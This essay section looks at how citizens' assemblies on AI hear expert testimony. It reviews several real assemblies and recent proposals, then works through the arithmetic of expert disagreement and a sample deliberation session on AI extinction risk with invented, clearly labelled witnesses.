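Jurors might choose between the witnesses by temperament, with cautious people siding with one and optimistic people with the other, without examining either case. But parts of the dispute are factual, including what AI systems did in tests and how quickly they have improved. A facilitator could have the jurors sort the witnesses' claims into those that evidence can settle by 2030 and those that depend on how much weight to give theory or past experience. The jurors could then spend their remaining questions on the factual claims and explain in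 their report how they dealt with the others.

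## Expert testimony in citizens' assemblies on AI

The forecasters spent eight weeks on one claim, while citizens' assemblies on AI have usually had a few days for much broader questions. The assembly with the best-documented speakers mainly had them explain the technology.

### Who addressed the citizens

In October 2023, Baobao Zhang, who studies the politics of AI at Syracuse University, and the Center for New Democratic Processes ran the Public Assembly on High Risk AI, the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. According to Brookings, the think tank that hosted the launch of the results, 40 randomly selected residents met online over eight days and heard from experts. The residents were paid for their time, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University.

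The residents discussed four uses of AI: administration, health, search and face recognition. These are ordinary uses that can harm particular people, although the assembly's name includes the words "high risk". Extinction was not a listed topic. Neither organisation names the experts or says who chose them or whether they answered questions together.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers invited 7,000 randomly chosen people to answer a survey, and 734 did. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend, and 40 were selected by a weighted draw. The 40 met for four days over two weekends in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals.

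Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the opening talk on how AI works, what it needs and which Swiss projects exist. Two members of the national parliament from different parties then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova, of the organisation CH++, were among the experts who gave talks and took questions. The organisers don't say who chose the speakers. They mention no opposing witnesses, and nothing in their account suggests that the two politicians represented opposite sides.

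Salathé was also one of the organisers. At the end, participants gave his centre 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, so they evidently didn't feel pushed. But they also viewed AI more favourably than before, and one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with Salathé's university among the examples. They may well have reached the same view with other speakers, since 57% of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. An organiser can avoid doubts about their own influence by inviting someone else to give the main talk.

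The participants did not choose extinction as one of their five issues. They came nearest to it in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

Residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, spent three weekends in the spring of 2026 deliberating on how their county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the number of residents as 29, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives it as 40. They heard from subject matter experts, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, on subjects such as privacy, human oversight and the environmental effects of AI. An outside body, FIDE North America, agreed to evaluate the process,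 and its evaluation could usefully describe how the experts appeared.

Members of a Belgian panel had already questioned an official judgment of risk. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) reports that they were surprised to learn that the European Union's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and that they asked for a high-risk classification. About 150 citizens on a larger European panel discussed AI alongside social media, education and crisis preparedness, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

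No citizens' assembly is known to have heard opposing witnesses on the claim that AI could cause human extinction. One may have done so without attracting attention, but organisers have no direct precedent to copy.

### Proposals for assemblies on frontier AI

In 2026 several writers and campaigners proposed assemblies with much more influence over the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. Their plans are more detailed about who should decide than about how those people should hear experts who disagree with each other.

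Hélène Landemore, who had joined Mercier in defending group discussion, argued for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), written with Sorota and Tang. In August 2026 she set out a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI systems would first consult people around the world and draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could change or replace the draft.

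Landemore accepts that governments must protect people from extinction, but she calls "doomism" a terrible organising principle and wants the public to decide what AI is for. She doesn't explain how participants would hear from experts. This gap would matter most in the first stage, because anyone who asked the AI system whether AI is dangerous would get an answer from a product whose maker has an interest in the dispute. Landemore recognises a similar problem with letting one company's system write the draft. She suggests that a dialogue between several systems could leave a record of rejected positions, though a few companies would still control all the systems.

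A month later she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly that would influence how fast frontier AI develops. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter will stay if they trust the others to, but will otherwise leave to catch a hare. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments would similarly prefer to slow down if each could be sure that the others were doing so.

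That requires evidence that rivals will believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can provide it if AI companies both engage them and define the thresholds for danger. The same doubt would apply if those evaluators testified to citizens, so an assembly should also hear from someone who can question the thresholds. Tang doesn't see assemblies as sufficient alone. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI that assemblies of randomly selected people were one of three methods that should operate at the same time.

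Pull the Plug, a British campaign, wants the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. The demand does not cover what evidence the citizens would hear before deciding. This omission is more serious for a binding assembly than for an advisory one, because nobody could correct a decision based on misleading testimony.

Critics of the campaign point out that large parts of the public have been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Supporters reply that assembly members, unlike most of the public, have time to study the issue and question experts. The Jackson County panel is partial evidence for this, since most members accepted the mainstream science on food safety. Other sceptics expect citizens to defer to experts and recommend something close to current policy. If they are right, whoever chooses the experts will have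 a large influence on the result.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) takes a less demanding approach. It describes an imaginary British assembly in which 100 citizens spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. They hear from experts, interest groups and the authority that would otherwise decide alone, and the government promises only to respond publicly. Including several kinds of witness doesn't ensure that any two witnesses will address the same claim.

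In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens a narrower choice. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would pick three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI system should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The council's members would first get three months of training, much longer than any citizens' jury, but experts in government and industry would compile the materials. Researchers who think AI companies are building something uncontrollable would have good reason to ask to respond to those materials.

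Other organisers are still working out their methods. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being set up with an initial focus on climate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A page on disputed testimony would be useful in such a toolkit.

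Farrell and Han argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that researchers focus too much on random selection and deliberation, the methods of citizens' assemblies, and should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Even a well-run session on AI extinction risk would inform only the people in the room unless the organisers published the testimony.

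As a compromise, Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing whether institutions acted properly, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed and specialist knowledge. On this view, citizens should find out why experts disagree about the probability of extinction, rather than vote on the probability themselves, and then say what governments should do while the disagreement lasts.

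### What a pair of experts shows

An organiser who invites one expert on each side guarantees a disagreement. Chance would produce one less often. If a share *p* of experts accepts a claim, the first of two randomly chosen experts might accept it and the second reject it, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the reverse might happen with the same probability. So

chance that the two disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

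The table applies this to the lake scientists and to the two thresholds in the latest survey of AI researchers.

| Claim | Share who accept it | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish will probably survive | 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| The risk of a mass die-off is at least 5% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| The chance of extinction or severe disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% | 26% | 50% | 24% |
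| The chance of extinction or severe disempowerment is at least 25% | 26% | 7% | 38% | 55% |

If the town picked two lake scientists at random, they would disagree about the fish less than one time in five. Two randomly chosen AI researchers would most likely both reject the claim at the 25% threshold.

Even in an evenly divided field, two random experts disagree only half the time, so a pair of witnesses who are certain to disagree doesn't by itself show false balance. It is more useful to compare the share of witnesses who accept the claim, which is always half in an opposing pair, with the share of experts who do. The difference is one percentage point at the 10% threshold, 24 points at the 25% threshold and 40 points for the fish.

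The calculation also leaves out how far apart the experts' estimates are. Researchers who say 9% and 11% are on opposite sides of the 10% threshold but differ by only two percentage points. An organiser who wants a lively debate is more likely to invite someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 99%.

Four witnesses can reflect the spread of researchers' views more closely than two. In the survey, about half of the researchers put the risk below 10%, a quarter put it from 10% to just under 25%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. An organiser could invite two witnesses from the lowest group and one from each of the others. Two of the four would then put the risk at 10% or more, and one would put it at 25% or more, close to the survey shares of 51% and 26%. Drawing four researchers at random would be less reliable, because there is about a 30% chance (0.74⁴) that none of them would put the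 risk at 25% or more.

A panel of witnesses chosen to match the split in expert opinion would only be as accurate as the survey that measured it. If the field were split 90 to 10, an organiser would need ten witnesses to show the proportions accurately, so telling the citizens the numbers would be more practical.

### A sample session on extinction risk

Suppose an organiser has one Saturday and 24 citizens. The claim is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. It has at least three parts:

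- Will developers build AI far more capable than people by 2100?
- If they do, will people fail to control it?
- If people fail, will everyone die or permanently lose control?

A month before the session, the organiser asks four possible witnesses for their estimates. The witnesses and figures here are invented.

| Witness | AI gets built | Control fails, if built | Failure is permanent or fatal | Overall risk |
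|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 95% | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Brandt | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Costa | 50% | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| Dunn | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.45% |

Each overall figure is the product of the three before it. Two of the four overall figures are below 10%, one is between 10% and 25%, and one is above 25%, which matches the survey proportions.

Costa and Dunn would both speak against the claim in an ordinary debate, but for different reasons. Costa doubts that anyone will build such a system this century, while Dunn expects it and thinks engineers will control it. Mitchell and LeCun differed in much the same way in Toronto. In this session, Adler would face Costa on the first part and Dunn on the second, so the citizens would always hear experts who disagree on the same question.

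The organiser can also use the figures to decide how to divide the time. If Adler accepted Costa's estimate for building the system, Adler's overall risk would fall from 53% to 28%. If Adler accepted Dunn's estimate for control, it would fall to less than 1%. The second part, on control, should therefore get the most time. The witnesses differ less on the third part. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how societies survive disasters, so the organiser invites a specialist in epidemics or emergency planning to help with that part.

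Splitting a claim can also mislead, because people who multiply several probabilities may end up with a lower figure than they believe, as the forecasters' arguments about what must go wrong and what must go right suggest. The organiser should first ask each witness for an overall estimate, then discuss any large difference between it and the product of their separate probabilities. These three parts also leave out the deliberate use of AI to make a biological weapon, so the organiser should give that route its own session or at least announce clearly that this one doesn't cover it.

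Two weeks before the session, the witnesses meet by video and write a joint statement. All four might agree that nobody has yet shown how to control an AI system far more capable than people. They might also record that Dunn expects engineers to solve this problem gradually, while Adler expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to try again. A neutral witness drafts an introduction, and the four can object to anything they find misleading.

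On the day, the citizens first guess in writing how many AI researchers in 100 would put the risk at 10% or more, and how many at 25% or more. The neutral witness then explains the terms, reads out the joint statement and gives the survey's answers, 51 and 26, with their date and the low response rate. The published shares cover only the whole outcome, so the organiser has to find or commission separate counts for the three parts, or tell the citizens that there are none.

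The first and third parts get 40 minutes each and the second gets 90. In each part, the two witnesses who disagree most speak for five minutes, and the citizens ask questions. Afterwards all the witnesses sit together for an hour and take one question from each of six groups of four citizens. Each question gets ten minutes, enough for four two-minute answers and a short exchange. A facilitator makes sure somebody asks what evidence would change each witness's mind.

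The neutral witness repeats the survey figures at the end, and the citizens estimate the researchers' opinions again from memory. They then discuss what the government should do. They could decide what chance of disaster would justify delaying a new system, and whether its developer must show it is safe or its critics must show it is dangerous. Following Xiyue's division of tasks, they don't vote on whether Adler or Dunn is right.

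### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody has tested this session as a whole. The evidence for its steps comes from other subjects and varies a great deal.

| Step | What supports it | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Split the claim into parts | Koonin's series of statements showed where six climate scientists began to disagree | Whether it helps citizens judge AI risk |
| Put opponents on the same part | People judged claims with known answers better after a debate than after an adviser who was often wrong | Whether it helps with forecasts |
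| Write a joint statement | Judges, lawyers and experts who used one mostly approved | Whether listeners judge more accurately |
| Add a neutral witness | Scottish jurors found the information helpful, but some doubted his neutrality | Whether it improves their judgment |
| State how experts are split | Experiments found that it reduces false balance | How well it works after a long live dispute about AI |
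| Question everyone together | Jurors in several cases found conflicts easier to understand | How much of this came from the panel itself |
| Match the witnesses to survey shares | Only the arithmetic | Whether citizens notice the proportions |

The expert count has the best support, because researchers have compared people who received one with people who didn't. It also takes the least work. The joint statement takes more work, but it would plausibly help citizens by giving them a short list of disputes to start with. Matching the witnesses to the survey is the easiest step to drop if four suitable people aren't available.

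There is little evidence on how expert testimony about AI extinction affects audiences. Kestin and Soares found that people at the Harvard event whose risk estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, with a correlation of 0.29. The audience heard one advocate and a moderator, so nobody knows whether four witnesses who disagreed would leave people more or less confident.

An organiser could test this by recruiting 48 citizens and randomly assigning half to hear only Adler and Dunn. Both groups would then answer the same questions about how researchers' opinions are distributed and why the witnesses disagree. With 24 people in each group, the comparison would reveal only large differences, but several organisers could use the same questions and combine their results.

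### Who deserves a seat

Both sides have reason to object to this session. People who fear extinction may say that Dunn hasn't earned equal standing. Half of the researchers put the risk below 10%, but many of them presumably say something like 5%, which is still a serious chance of disaster. Dunn says 0.45% and would get a quarter of the seats. The worried side can also cite Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, which quotes Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned.

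Marks was describing a general impression, which nobody can check without surveying those employees. But the complaint about Dunn is reasonable, and the organiser should find out how many researchers put the risk below 1% before filling that seat. If very few do, the organiser could give both seats to people nearer 5% and let one of them present Dunn's argument about control. People usually defend an argument better when they believe it, though, so it would probably be better to invite Dunn and tell the citizens how rare the view is.

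Some people who worry about extinction would argue that sceptics should get less time because, if the sceptics are wrong, the result would be fatal. That is a good reason for citizens to be cautious when they choose a policy, but it doesn't help them work out whether Dunn is right. Citizens who learned that the organiser had limited the sceptics' time for this reason might also trust the worried experts less.

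People who think extinction risk is a distraction object to holding the session at all. They argue that giving the subject a whole Saturday, with official witnesses and survey figures, presents it to citizens as a leading problem before anyone has spoken. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a related point to the US Senate, saying that while many people were discussing long-term existential risks, there were concrete issues on which the government could act at once (Givens, 2023). Only 3% of the researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry.

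This objection concerns how the organiser chose the subject, so choosing fair witnesses can't answer it. The experts could be balanced on extinction while nobody spoke about people who had lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm. An organiser with several days could start with short talks on different dangers and let the citizens divide the remaining time between those dangers. Fluent speakers would have an advantage, but the citizens would at least have compared the subjects before committing a day to one.

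Leaving extinction out also influences citizens. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Concern about control isn't the same as fear of extinction. The participants later chose work as one of the assembly's five issues, but not control. They made that choice after hearing the speakers, and the organisers' account of the talks doesn't mention loss of control, so a speaker on the subject might have changed their choice.

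An assembly's agenda should depend partly on what its commissioning body can do. Snohomish County's council controls how its own departments use AI but has no power over the companies that train frontier systems, so it had good reason to leave out extinction risk. An assembly meant to set the pace of frontier AI, as Landemore and Tang propose, would have to discuss extinction risk, because how fast development should go depends largely on how dangerous it is.
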